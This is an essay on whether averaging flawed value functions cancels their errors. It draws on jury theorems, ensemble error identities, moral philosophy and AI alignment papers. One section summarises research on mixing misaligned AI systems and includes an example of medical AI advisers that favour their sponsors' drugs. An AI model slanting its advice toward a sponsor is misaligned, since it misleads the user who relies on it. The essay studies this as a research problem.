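# Whether averaging many mistaken value functions yields a good value function

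## What it means to average mistaken value functions

A value function is a rule that gives every outcome a number for how good it is. (In machine learning, the term instead means a prediction of future reward.) Some value functions come from moral theories, such as a simple utilitarian one that adds up everybody's happiness. Others come from people's preferences or from the scoring programs engineers use to train AI systems. Probably every value function that anyone has written down is wrong somewhere. Combining many of them might cancel out their faults, as combining many rough guesses at a weight sometimes does. Ethicists, statisticians and social choice theorists (who study how individual preferences combine into collective decisions) have each worked on part of the question of when it is reasonable to expect this.

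### Scores, standards and regret

A value function is mistaken only relative to some standard. Depending on the problem, that standard may be the moral truth, if there is one, or what a person would value after careful reflection, or what a machine's designer intended.

Suppose a town has a bequest that will pay for one building, and three councillors, Adler, Brandt and Cole, score each proposed building by how much good they think it would do. The bottom row shows the right scores, which nobody in the town knows.

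| | Clinic | Library | Stadium | Top choice | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adler | 10 | 4 | 5 | clinic | 0 |
| Brandt | 5 | 9 | 3 | library | 2 |
| Cole | 9 | 5 | 4 | clinic | 0 |
| Average | 8 | 6 | 4 | clinic | 0 |
| Standard | 8 | 6 | 2 | clinic | 0 |

Regret is the value lost, as measured by the standard, by acting on a function instead of on the standard. Acting on Brandt's scores means choosing the library, which is worth 6, over the clinic, which is worth 8, so the regret is 2.

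The councillors' three functions form a profile. An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns a profile into one function, one ranking or one choice. Averaging is the rule that multiplies each function's score for an outcome by a weight and adds the results, where the weights sum to one (in the table, each is a third). Another of the many rules is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that uses only the rankings. With three candidates, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none, so the clinic gets 5 points, the library 3 and the stadium 1. The clinic wins under both rules, but if Brandt had given the library 20 instead of 9, the library would have won on the average and still lost on the Borda count.

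In this table, averaging gives the correct scores for the clinic and the library because the councillors' errors cancel. Their scores for the clinic, for example, are 2 too high, 3 too low and 1 too high. But all three councillors overrate the stadium, so its average score is 2 points too high. A mistake that all or most of the functions make in the same direction is a shared error, and averaging does not remove it.

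A value function usually has to weigh several considerations against each other. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, give the example of an automated moderator deciding whether to take down the wartime photograph known as "Napalm Girl", which shows a naked child but is also an important historical record. The weighing might end with 3 points for removal and 4 for leaving it up. A value function can get this wrong by misjudging the weights or by leaving out a consideration altogether. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, pictured human values as a sum of hundreds of components, and a designer's short list of moral principles as an attempt to copy the first ten. He expected the copies to be sloppy but thought the omitted components were the greater danger. The difference matters for averaging because designers who copy a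 component badly may well err in different directions, whereas designers who all forget the same component make a shared error.

### Pooling evidence or settling a compromise

The table has a bottom row, and much depends on whether a real problem has one too.

If all the functions are estimates of one common standard, combining them pools evidence. Each score equals the true score plus an error, so the average score equals the true score plus the average error. The word "mistaken" fits this case directly. The functions differ only in their errors, and everyone has reason to want those errors to shrink.

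The councillors may instead want different things. Perhaps Brandt's household would use the library every day and Adler has a sick child. Then there is no common bottom row, and combining their functions is a way to compromise between their claims. Each score is that councillor's own true score plus an error, so averaging the scores gives the average of three different standards plus the average error. The councillors would still disagree if every error were removed. Whether the averaged standard is a good one to act on is then a question about fairness, which more accurate estimates won't answer.

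A party to a compromise can have a mistaken value function only if it can be wrong about its own considered values. Yudkowsky offers two cases. In the first, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. He is mistaken about a fact, but there is nothing wrong with how he scores outcomes. In the second, Fred has decided to kill Steve and gives a high-minded reason for it, but the real cause is hatred. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he did, he would look back on the decision with horror. Here Fred's present scores depart from values that are recognisably his own, so it makes sense to call the scores mistaken even if nobody else shares those values. Someone who thinks a person's preferences can't be mistaken in this way can still average preferences, but only as a way to divide influence, since there would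 be no errors to correct.

We cannot tell from the scores alone whether Brandt's 9 for the library overestimates the good it would do the town or accurately reports what Brandt wants. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) find the same ambiguity in the ordinary training of language models. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and engineers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores the language model's outputs and is then used to train it. The usual method treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. This has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. Where they disagree, fitting the reward model determines how their values are traded off, in a way that is hard to see from outside.

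The kind of preference being averaged also matters. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes self-regarding preferences from all-things-considered ones, which concern overall goodness and include moral considerations, and distinguishes both from the preferences a particular technique elicits. Equal weights are a natural choice for self-regarding preferences, but they look less natural for all-things-considered judgements because a careless judgement is worse evidence than a careful one. The paper also warns against confusing an aggregation rule with the standard of rightness. For example, if a town defined the right building as whichever one scores highest on average, it would have no way to discover that all its councillors overrate stadiums.

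So we have to choose a reading before doing any arithmetic, and that choice is partly moral. Baum and Slavkovik argue that collecting everyone's opinions does not spare designers from doing ethics, because somebody still has to decide whose judgements count, how to measure them and which rule combines them. In their view, handing the question to the public only moves the moral commitments, often to where they are harder to inspect.

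### Close to the standard, or right about the best option

An averaged function can be good because its scores are close to the standard across all the outcomes, or because the option it ranks first is a good one. The average in the table is good in both ways. Its scores differ from the standard by two-thirds of a point per building, compared with one and a third for Cole's scores and two and a third for those of each of the other two councillors. It also ranks the clinic first.

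A value function's average error can be a poor guide to the regret of acting on it. Suppose the town is choosing among a hundred projects, the best of which is worth 8, and a value function scores ninety-nine of them exactly right. The remaining project is a ring road that would drive several hundred families from their homes, and it is worth −50 by the standard. The function gives no weight to evictions, which none of the other projects involve, and it scores the road at 9. Its average error over the hundred projects is 0.59 points, smaller than for anything in the table above, but it ranks the road first, and the regret of building the road is 58. A function that scores every project 5 points too high has an average error more than eight times as large, but acting on it causes no regret because the ranking is unchanged.

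The right test depends on how the average will be used. Someone who wants to know roughly how good a typical project is should check that the average is close to the true values, but someone who will build whatever scores highest should check the top of the list, especially for anything terrible. AI training puts designers in the second position more than one might think. Halpern and colleagues point out that a reward model with good aggregation properties need not produce a system that behaves well, since training can magnify small errors. In the standard formula, a gap of 0.1 between the scores of two answers multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by about 1.1 when the setting for training pressure is 1, and by nearly 150 when it is 50.

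### Scores, ideal points and parameters

"Averaging value functions" usually means averaging their scores, outcome by outcome, as in the table. People sometimes average other things under the same name.

One way to average value functions is to average their ideal points, meaning the outcomes they rank first. If one person likes a room at 18 degrees and another at 22, setting the thermostat to 20 averages their ideal points, and nobody needs to know how strongly either feels. This can go wrong when the middle is worse than both ends. If one value function ranks a school site on the north bank of a river first and another ranks a site on the south bank first, the midpoint may be in the river. Averaging their scores would avoid this, because both score the river very low.

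The other thing that can be averaged is a function's parameters, the numbers a model uses to compute its scores. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used 18 million comparisons from 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine, a website where people choose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Their method learns a model of each voter and then merges the models into one. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) describes the merging step as averaging the voters' preference vectors, lists of weights on features such as the number and age of the victims. To score an option, the car would multiply each feature by its averaged weight and add up the results. According to *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023), averaging parameters is common in "virtual democracy",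 the proposal to automate decisions by predicting how people would vote.

For plain weighted sums like these, averaging the weights gives the same answer as averaging the scores, but for other functions, averaging the parameters and averaging the scores can give different answers. If one function scores a benefit of size *x* as *x* and another scores it as *x* cubed, then at *x* = 2 the scores are 2 and 8, which average to 5. Averaging the exponents, 1 and 3, gives *x* squared, and a score of 4.

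### Where the question comes from

People hoped that errors would cancel long before anyone proposed applying the idea to values. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a majority of independent jurors, each more often right than wrong, is more likely to be right than any one of them. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton published an analysis of a competition at a livestock show, where visitors guessed the dressed weight of an ox. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, used Galton's worksheets to correct several slips in the analysis. The 787 usable guesses had a standard deviation of about 62 pounds, and their mean was 1,197 pounds, which matched the ox's dressed weight. Galton preferred the median, 1,208 pounds, because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low. He gave the mean only when a correspondent raised it.

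Galton thought the result was creditable to "the trustworthiness of a democratic judgment". But it is a large step from guessing an ox's weight to voting. An ox has a weight that can be measured on scales. Voters in an election may be estimating something in common, but they may also just want different governments.

The utilitarians of the same two centuries added up values for another reason. They held that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total happiness, counting each person equally. For a utilitarian, that total is the standard itself, not an estimate of a further standard, and the people whose happiness goes into it need not have made any mistake.

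Yudkowsky's 2004 essay brought these concerns together in coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for the goal of a future superintelligent machine. The machine would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we wished to be and had grown up further together, rather than follow moral principles written in by its builders. It would model individual minds, extrapolate their wishes under those conditions, and act where the extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky named three problems to watch for: spread, where the result is unpredictable; muddle, where a person's wishes contradict each other; and distance, where the result is so far from the present person that it would be hard to explain to them. The strength and clarity of preferences would count as well as the number of people who held them, so a weak and muddled preference of 60 per cent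 of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one of 10 per cent. Bringing something about would take more consensus than preventing it. Yudkowsky began to doubt these rules before he had finished the essay, and came to treat the whole procedure as a first step, used to ask humanity what should replace it.

The proposal corrects each person's mistakes before combining their values, so it relies less on errors cancelling out than a plain average would. It also doesn't specify that the values should be averaged. One reader, Samantha Atkins, asked whether some rare individual's vision might be a better goal than a collective one. Yudkowsky replied that a machine could recognise the better vision only by consulting people's own judgement of what is wiser, which is the purpose of the extrapolation. Phil Goetz, who thought that most people expected the combining step to be an average, argued in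 2010 that averaging would be worse than choosing one person's value system. In the model he used, averaging increases the conflict among the values inside a system.

Later writers on AI have turned to aggregation both because people disagree and because they make mistakes. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) cites Prasad's claim that the field needs social choice because people disagree about ethical values, but replies that such procedures seem unable to settle who has standing or how to measure and combine what they want. Noothigattu and colleagues quote a position paper by Conitzer and co-authors, which suggests that a machine built on many people's moral views might be morally better than any individual, possibly because each person's "idiosyncratic moral mistakes" would disappear once many views were combined. This reasoning treats people's views as evidence to be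 pooled, and it covers only mistakes that people don't share. Yet Noothigattu and colleagues use voting because there is no agreed statement of ethical principles by which to judge a vote mistaken.

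## When averaging cancels errors

When value functions all estimate one common standard, statisticians can calculate exactly how much error remains after averaging. The results are less encouraging than Galton's ox example, because even a modest amount of shared error removes most of the benefit.

### How much error is left

Suppose *n* people each estimate how good the clinic is. If people in general overrate clinics by half a point, every estimate has a bias, *b*, of half a point. The rest of a person's error is a deviation, which averages zero over many such estimates. The average square of the deviation is its variance, σ². The correlation between two people's deviations, ρ, measures how closely they vary together. It is 0 if the deviations are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

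Averaging leaves the bias alone, because the average of *n* copies of *b* is *b*. The deviations do shrink. To find the variance of their average, we square their sum, take the expected value and divide by *n*². The squared sum contains *n* terms in which a deviation multiplies itself, each worth σ² on average, and *n*(*n* − 1) terms in which it multiplies somebody else's, each worth ρσ². Adding the squared bias gives:

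expected squared error of the average = *b*² + σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

*When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) gives a more general version, in which people may differ in their biases, variances and weights.

If 100 people each have no bias and a variance of 1, each person's expected squared error is 1. If their deviations are uncorrelated, their average has an expected squared error of 0.01, or a typical error of a tenth of a point. If the correlation is 0.3, the expected squared error is 0.307, and the typical error is more than half a point. The average of these 100 people is then only slightly more accurate than the average of three independent people, and increasing the number to a million would only reduce the expected squared error to 0.3. A bias of half a point adds another 0.25, however many people there are.

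Correlation can produce shared errors even without bias. Suppose everyone in the town reads the same newspaper, which overrates clinics in some years and underrates them in others. The readers' errors balance out over decades, but in the year the town chooses its building, nearly all of them lean the same way. Conversation can have the same effect. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite an experiment by Lorenz and co-authors in which people's predictions were more strongly correlated when they could see one another's, which can make the crowd's estimate worse.

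Negatively correlated deviations cancel better than independent ones. If two people's deviations are exact opposites, their average is the truth, whereas averaging two independent people only halves their expected squared error. Davis-Stober and colleagues conclude that the best judge to add to a crowd is the one most different from the rest, and compare this to hedging a portfolio with an asset that does well when the others do badly. In a large group, the pairs can't all be strongly negatively correlated. Among a hundred people, the lowest correlation that every pair can have is −1/99, though at that value their deviations cancel completely.

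### Disagreement and error

The formula above describes what happens on average over many occasions. A second result holds for any set of numbers on a single occasion, with no assumptions about probability.

Call the truth *t*, one person's estimate *x* and the average of all the estimates *m*. The person's error, *x* − *t*, is the sum of *x* − *m* and *m* − *t*. Its square is therefore

(*x* − *m*)² + (*m* − *t*)² + 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*)

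Now average this over all the people. The last term disappears, because the estimates' distances above and below their own average sum to zero. The first term becomes the spread of the estimates, meaning their average squared distance from *m*. Rearranging gives:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − spread

Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived this identity for neural networks that predict a quantity jointly. It also holds for unequal weights, provided that they sum to one and the same weights apply to every term. The social scientist Scott Page calls it the diversity prediction theorem. His figures for Galton's ox are 0.6 = 2,956.0 − 2,955.4, so a typical guess was more than 50 pounds out and the average less than one. (Wallis's corrected data have a wider spread and no error in the mean, but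 the lesson is the same.)

Since the spread can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the mean squared error of the members. So for someone who has many mistaken value functions and doesn't know which to trust, averaging the functions' scores does at least as well on squared error as picking one function at random does on average, however bad they are.

Having a smaller error than the typical member is a low bar for an average. Suppose the truth is 10 and three people estimate 6, 10 and 20. Their squared errors are 16, 0 and 100, with a mean of 38.7. The average estimate is 12, with a squared error of 4, and the difference of 34.7 is the variance of the three estimates. The average is therefore far better than the typical estimate but worse than the best one, which was exactly right.

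Applied to the three councillors and their bequest, the identity gives a striking result:

| | Councillors' mean squared error | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0 |
| Library | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0 |
| Stadium | 4.67 | 0.67 | 4 |

Individually, the councillors judge all three buildings equally badly. For the clinic and the library, their errors come entirely from disagreeing with each other, so averaging removes them. For the stadium, they mostly agree, so averaging removes only a seventh of the squared error. Someone who saw only the councillors' scores would probably trust the average most for the stadium, the only building it gets wrong.

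As Krogh and Vedelsby point out, we can measure the spread of the value functions' estimates without knowing the true values. If the spread is large, their mean squared error must be at least as large. But a small spread doesn't mean that the error is small, because a shared bias adds to their errors without adding to the distances between them. Strongly biased value functions may therefore disagree little and gain little from averaging. Wide disagreement is a reliable sign that some of the value functions are badly wrong, but agreement is reassuring only if we have some other reason to think that they don't share their mistakes.

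The guarantee depends on how we measure error. According to *Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013), the identity in this form applies only to squared error. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which concerns teams of AI forecasters, cites an extension by Wood and co-authors to a wider family of measures, including the logarithmic scores common in forecasting. The weaker claim, that the average beats a randomly chosen answer, needs only a strictly convex measure, as *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023) explains. Roughly, this means that each further step away from the truth adds a larger penalty than the last. The claim can fail for other measures. For example, if only an exact hit counts and one of the estimates 6, 10 and 20 is correct, choosing one at random succeeds a third of the time, but their average,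 12, is always wrong. As the ring road example showed, a small average error can also occur with a large regret.

### Averages, experts and odd ones out

Even when an average is worse than its best member, we usually can't use that member instead because nobody knows who it is. In the example above, the person who said 10 stands out only once we know the truth. Davis-Stober and colleagues compare a crowd with a person drawn from it by a lottery, which may favour people with good records. A simple average can do worse than a lottery that leans heavily towards experts, but some set of weights, fixed in advance, always does at least as well as the lottery. This follows from the identity. If the lottery picks Adler half the time and Brandt and Cole a quarter of the time each, then averaging with weights of a half, a quarter and a quarter cannot have a larger expected squared error than the lottery.

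They go further and claim that a weighted average is almost always preferable to picking the best member, even when the members are biased, unless one can identify the best member with certainty. Part of their evidence is a reanalysis of a sports-betting study by Simmons and co-authors, who had deliberately increased people's bias by changing the betting information. The crowd's predictions were not especially accurate, but they were better than the individuals' predictions under every treatment, contrary to the original study's findings. I think this is normal for biased groups, whose average is poor but still better than most of the alternatives.

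The same reasoning can favour a worse judge over a better one. Suppose the truth is 10, and two people have both said 13. A third person who says 12 is off by only 2 and brings the average to 12.7. Someone who says 5 is off by 5 but brings the average to 10.3. By this logic, a designer who already has several similar value functions might benefit from adding a cruder one built on different assumptions.

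Greater disagreement improves the average only when it raises the individual errors by less than it raises the spread. If the person who said 20 in the earlier example had said 50, the spread would have risen from about 35 to about 395, but the individual squared errors would have risen by even more on average, so the squared error of the average would have gone from 4 to 144. *A Survey on Epistemic (Model) Uncertainty in Supervised Learning* (2021) warns that making a group of models more diverse may also raise the members' average error, so people who build such groups have to trade one against the other. Krogh and Vedelsby met this trade-off when they trained five networks to copy a square wave. They held back different examples from each network, hoping that the extra disagreement would outweigh the lost training. Holding back 40 of the 200 examples left the error of the average about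 the same, and in other set-ups holding back examples sometimes helped and sometimes hurt.

*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects to a broader enthusiasm for diversity. It mainly criticises the Hong-Page theorem, which people often summarise as "diversity trumps ability", and argues that ability matters considerably more under realistic assumptions. It finds similar problems with how people use the diversity prediction theorem. That theorem is an algebraic identity and isn't in dispute, but people can't assume that the members' errors stay fixed when the spread increases, because both depend on the same estimates.

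### Majority votes

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns votes instead of scores. Suppose one of two options is better, and each person votes for the one their value function scores higher. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that each voter is right or wrong independently of the others. It follows that the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches certainty, just as the more often we toss a coin biased towards heads, the surer we can be that most tosses will land heads.

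If voters err independently and each is right 60 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time (0.6³ for a unanimous correct vote, plus 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 for a split one), and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent of the time. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2 per cent of the time, which is much worse than a single voter. A shared tendency to pick the worse option affects a vote roughly as a bias affects an average, except that with many voters, even a slight tendency makes the majority almost certain to be wrong.

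Independence is the harder assumption to defend. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2021), in *Jury Theorems*, their entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, warn against inferring it from a secret ballot. Secrecy stops one vote from influencing another, but the votes may still have common causes, such as the same witness reports, the same language and concepts, or the same hot courtroom. According to Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, jurors arguably always share such a cause, because they all see one body of evidence and reach the truth only through it. Hansen and Salamon proved a machine learning version of the theorem in 1990, for groups of neural networks. *Generating Accurate and Diverse Members of a Neural-network Ensemble* remarks that the theorem's assumptions "rarely hold in practice".

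A little misleading evidence is enough to limit the majority's accuracy. Suppose that a false report leads all 101 voters to the wrong answer in a fifth of cases, and that in the rest each voter is independently right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is then right in 98 per cent of the remaining cases, or about 78 per cent of all cases, and adding voters could not raise this above 80 per cent. The same limit applies if the report only lowers each voter's chance of being right from 60 to 40 per cent, in which case the majority of 101 is right about 79 per cent of the time overall.

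The theorem's independence assumption is more plausible if we sort cases by their common causes, which holds the evidence fixed, but its competence assumption then fails in cases with misleading evidence, where voters are more often wrong than right. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the fundamental tension between independence and competence. They respond by requiring only that high competence be at least as common as the corresponding low competence. For example, voters must be 60 per cent reliable at least as often as they are 40 per cent reliable. The example of the half-persuasive report meets this condition. Larger groups then still do better than smaller ones, a conclusion they defend while rejecting the idea that huge groups become infallible.

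The theorem also requires that a decision can be correct or incorrect, an assumption that is more controversial for values and preferences than for beliefs. Someone who accepts it for moral questions still has to ask whether people's moral errors have common causes, which the theorem can't establish.

### Mixing misaligned AI systems

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of cancelling errors to AI systems whose goals differ from their user's. They assume that some weighted average of the systems' value functions, with non-negative weights summing to one, is within a small margin ε of the user's value function for every action and every state of the world, perhaps after adding a constant to all the scores. They call this market alignment. It doesn't require any single system's value function to be close to the user's. The weights may be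 very unequal, and the assumption becomes easier to satisfy as more varied systems enter the market.

The main example is a doctor who consults several medical AI systems, each sponsored by a drug company. Every system prefers better treatments, other things being equal, but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Suppose three drugs are truly worth 7, 6 and 5, and each company's system adds 3 points to its own. Each system then ranks its sponsor's drug first, but the averages are 8, 7 and 6, which is the right order, because each drug gets a bonus from exactly one system. This works only if all the relevant companies take part, and the biases cancel only when the sponsored drugs are compared with each other. If physiotherapy is worth 7.5 and has no sponsor, the average wrongly ranks the first drug above it, because the drug gets a bonus and physiotherapy doesn't.

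A second route to market alignment bears more directly on averaging mistaken value functions. Suppose developers all aim at the user's values and miss at random, so that each system's scores are right in expectation (no bias) and independent of the other systems' scores (no correlation). Collina and colleagues prove that with enough systems, the simple average will probably be within ε of the truth on every score at once. On a scale from 0 to 1, with 1,000 combinations of action and state, 530 systems are enough under their bound to get every score within 0.1 with 95 per cent probability. For a million combinations, 876 are enough. The number of combinations therefore matters little, and the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that the errors are random and independent.

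Two main tests, each with a hundred AI agents, examined whether good mixtures exist in practice. The first used 1,000 moral scenarios from ETHICS, a collection of cases for testing language models' moral judgement. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored each scenario from 0 to 100 while playing an everyday person who relies on gut feeling, and these scores served as the user's true values. The hundred agents were the same model given reworded versions of that instruction. The second test used film ratings from the MovieLens dataset. The true values were each film's average rating from people, and the agents were a language model given a hundred versions of an instruction to rate films as an average viewer.

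On ETHICS, the best weighted mixture had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single agent's. On MovieLens, the reduction was about 71 per cent when the weights had to sum to one, and about 75 per cent when they only had to be non-negative. The simple average did poorly in both tests, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single agent. This is consistent with the identity, which guarantees only that the average beats the typical agent. The simple average's poor results also suggest that the agents shared a good deal of error, as one might expect of agents made by rewording one instruction a hundred times.

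The success of the weighted mixtures is weaker evidence than it looks. Collina and colleagues fitted the weights to the known answers on four-fifths of the items and measured the error on the remaining fifth. This is a fair test of whether a good mixture exists and carries over to new items. But a designer needs the user's own scores for many cases to find the weights, and with those scores is no longer relying on errors to cancel. The fitting can also drop or down-weight agents that add nothing. When the weights only had to be non-negative, the best mixture used about 18 of the hundred agents on ETHICS and about 26 on MovieLens. Krogh and Vedelsby had noted that the best weight for a network may be zero if the network is very inaccurate or too similar to the others.

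The ETHICS result has a further weakness because its "truth" was a model's output, whereas the MovieLens ratings came from people. The ETHICS test shows that a mixture of reworded instructions can imitate the original instruction, but it gives little evidence about whether one could imitate a person's morality. The researchers got similar results with more varied agents, including a utilitarian, a legal analyst and a social justice advocate for ETHICS and fans of different genres for MovieLens. They also ran a test on American opinion polls, which an earlier version of the paper, *Alignment via Competition*, does not report. Across a wide range of questions, mixtures of nine language models' answers matched individual people's answers better than any one model did.

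Some of their other data show that averaging cannot remove an error that all the value functions make in the same direction. For a simulation of competing systems, they built value functions from the ratings of real film fans, defining a fan of a genre as someone who had rated at least 20 films in it with an average of 4 or more out of 5. This selects people who give high ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the public as a whole gives *True Lies* 0.70, while the six groups of fans give it between 0.77 and 0.85, so no weighted average of the groups' scores can fall below 0.77. Subtracting a constant from every film's score helps, but the simple average of the groups' scores exceeds the public's by 0.115 for *True Lies* and by only 0.035 for *The Shawshank Redemption*, so no single constant corrects both.

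The paper's central theorems concern competition, and they don't require anyone to compute an average or know the weights. In the simplest version, each provider commits to a way of conversing with users, and the user tries them all and keeps the one that serves her best. In equilibrium, no provider gains by changing its approach alone. If the user were doing much worse than she would with a perfectly aligned system, any provider could win her over by behaving like one. Since none does, each must like the current outcome at least as much as the one it would get by switching. A weighted sum of the providers' value functions is nearly the user's own, so she can't be much worse off in the current outcome either. Collina and colleagues show that her loss is at most 2ε.

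The result depends on the providers responding to each other. In the paper's counterexample, a judge hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer whose value functions add up exactly to the judge's. The defendant is guilty with probability two-thirds, and each lawyer chooses what to reveal as if the other didn't exist. The prosecutor reveals nothing, since the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reveals just enough to get all of the innocent and half of the guilty acquitted. The judge ends up right two-thirds of the time, which is no better than convicting everyone without hearing the lawyers. Collina and colleagues describe their analysis as highly stylised. It assumes that providers reach an equilibrium that may be very hard to compute, that the user draws the right conclusions from what she learns, and that all the users she represents share one value function.

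## Whether moral errors are independent enough to cancel

Averaging removes the errors that differ between value functions and keeps the errors they share. In Galton's competition, people could measure the visitors' shared error by weighing the ox, but nobody can check a moral judgement that way. So to decide whether moral errors are likely to cancel, we have to ask what a moral error would be and what would cause it.

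### What makes a moral judgement mistaken

Most people judge that parents owe more to their own children than to strangers. Philosophers disagree about what could make that judgement wrong.

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues against moral realism, which she defines as the view that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. If realism is true, all of humanity could be wrong about children and strangers, and could stay wrong however long it thought. Everyone's value function is then judged by the same standard, and averaging the functions pools evidence about that standard, though the evidence may be poor.

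Other philosophers tie value to a corrected version of people's attitudes. On one such view, which Street uses as an example, a person has a reason to help strangers if she would think so in reflective equilibrium, the state she would reach by adjusting her judgements until they fitted together. Her present judgement can therefore be mistaken, but each person has her own standard. Averaging the judgements that one person makes in different moods may give a good estimate of her standard. Averaging across people estimates a common standard only if reflection would lead them all to the same judgements. Otherwise the result is a compromise between many standards. Whether people would converge is an open question.

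A third group holds that moral claims state no facts. On this view, "cruelty is wrong" expresses disapproval of cruelty and can't be correct or mistaken, though people can still make factual mistakes. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, compares two anti-Semites who advocate genocide, one because he believes in a Jewish conspiracy and the other because he thinks death a just punishment for rejecting Jesus. Williams, a realist, thinks both are mistaken and about equally guilty. Someone in the third group may abhor both but can call only the conspiracy theorist mistaken. If this group is right, averaging might cancel people's factual errors, but any remaining disagreement would be between attitudes, and averaging those would only produce a compromise.

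These views also disagree about which shared tendencies are errors. Suppose everyone cares a hundred times more about their own child than about a stranger's, and would still do so after full reflection. To a realist, this could be a large shared error. If value depends on idealised attitudes, the preference is not an error, and an average that preserves it is correct. Shared error is therefore a greater threat on the realist view, but it is possible on the other view too, because people could share a bias that all of them would reject on reflection.

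### Moral intuitions as noisy data

The economist Robin Hanson treats moral intuitions as imprecise measurements. In *Minimal Morality*, he observes that people's intuitions about a case depend on its description and differ within and between cultures, which suggests a lot of noise. When scientists fit a curve to noisy points, a curve that bends to pass near every point mostly follows the noise, so the noisier the data, the simpler the curve should be. Hanson thinks the same is true of moral principles. The simplest pattern he can find is that it is usually good for people to get what they want if nobody else minds, as when someone picks up a dropped pencil. He generalises this into something close to preference utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by how well they satisfy people's preferences. This principle also accounts for many apparent exceptions. For instance, people who defend a rule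 against lying usually point out that lies harm the deceived more than they benefit the liar.

One reader of the essay objected that picking up a pencil isn't a moral matter. The objection seems serious, because the data Hanson trusts most come from cases where nobody's interests conflict, and he uses them to draw conclusions about cases where they do. Hanson is more cautious in *Why health is not special*, where he says that expecting more error favours simpler principles, which "might, but need not" lead all the way to utilitarianism.

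With enough data, even noisy data, a statistician can predict each new value by averaging the nearest observed ones instead of fitting a simple rule. Courts do something similar when they follow precedent. Given a thousand judgements about broken promises, we could decide a new case by averaging the judgements about the most similar cases, which would remove much of the noise without requiring one principle to cover every promise. But if people misjudge all the similar cases in the same direction, the average will be wrong in that direction too.

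According to *A summary of Nicholas Beckstead’s writing on Bayesian Ethics*, the philosopher recommends relying less on intuitions, and more on our prior views of which moral theories are plausible, both when intuitions are noisy and when they have a systematic bias of unknown size or direction.

More data help with noise but not with bias. Suppose that we have a prior guess about how bad a certain lie is, with an error variance of 1, and that each judge we consult has independent noise with a variance of 1. If *n* judges also share a bias with variance τ², and we don't know its direction, the estimate with the smallest expected squared error puts this much weight on the judges' average and the rest on our prior guess:

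weight on the judges = 1 / (1 + τ² + 1/*n*)

With a hundred judges and no shared bias, the weight is 99 per cent. If the shared bias has a variance of 1, the weight drops to just under 50 per cent, and adding more judges cannot raise it above 50. A large survey of intuitions should therefore almost settle the matter for someone who thinks moral errors are mostly noise, but not for someone who suspects a large shared bias.

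### Biases that point in different directions

Self-interest is probably the best candidate for a moral bias that cancels. Landlords and tenants, for example, each overrate their own group's claims. In a hypothetical valley, residents must choose between an irrigation channel for the farmers, repairs to the fishery, and leaving more water for a downstream village that has no say in the decision. Every farmer scores the channel 5 points too high, every fisher does the same for the fishery, and all their other scores are correct.

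| | True worth | Average of 80 farmers and 20 fishers | Average of 50 farmers and 50 fishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel | 5 | 9 | 7.5 |
| Fishery | 6 | 7 | 8.5 |
| Water for the village | 8 | 8 | 8 |

When farmers are the large majority, the worst project wins. With equal numbers, the channel and the fishery get the same bonus and are ranked correctly, but the village still loses because nobody in the pool is biased in its favour. The doctor's medical AI systems in the previous section had the same problem with physiotherapy, which had no sponsor. Opposing biases cancel only among options whose value someone exaggerates, and only if those biases have equal weight.

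People also take on the biases of their groups. Greene, a psychologist who studies moral judgement, argues that our moral intuitions are unreliable when groups with competing interests and values disagree. People acquire their intuitions through training, which may reinforce the differences between groups if it comes from their own group. Members of the same group would then make correlated errors, though different groups might err in different directions.

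If members of a group share moral errors, the number of groups in an average may matter more than the number of people. Suppose a person's error is the sum of three independent parts, each with a variance of 1. Everyone shares the first part, members of the same culture share the second, and the third is unique to each person. One person's expected squared error is 3. Averaging a thousand people from a single culture reduces it only to about 2, but averaging a thousand people drawn equally from ten cultures reduces it to about 1.1. Adding more people or cultures cannot reduce it below 1, because everyone shares the first part.

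### Influences common to all judges

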